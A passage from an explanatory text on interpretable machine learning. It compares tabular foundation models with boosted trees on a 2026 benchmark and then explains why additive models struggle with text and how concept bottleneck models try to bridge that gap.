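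By November 2026, foundation models for tables, which learn from many other tables in advance, had moved far ahead of boosted trees. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a ranking in which the leading model, Kumo-Tabular, has 1,957 Elo points and a tuned ensemble of CatBoost, another kind of boosted trees, has 1,169. That lead corresponds to winning about 99% of comparisons between the two. Elo counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, but the errors also differ, since the best method for each data set has an error that is on average 4% below Kumo-Tabular's and 21% below CatBoost's. An additive model that ties with boosted trees may therefore be considerably less accurate than the best available black box, except on data so noisy that a better model can gain little.

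### Why text is different

A table of 23 columns has 253 possible pairs, few enough to search for interactions. Text has no such columns. The closest equivalent is an additive model with one contribution per word. That model would have to give "not" the same value in "not good" and "not bad", even though the word should lower the rating in the first phrase and raise it in the second. Terms for pairs of words could handle this case, but a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and many meanings depend on longer phrases.

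Language models solve this problem by learning features from the text, but those features have no names. A concept bottleneck is meant to turn them into something like the columns of a table, such as scores for food and service, and then usually applies a linear layer, the simplest additive model. The evidence from tables is relevant to that last step. If the scores are correct and cover what matters, combining them simply may lose little accuracy, particularly when ratings are noisy. The evidence doesn't show how much information the model loses in producing the scores, or whether a food score also encodes some of the final rating.
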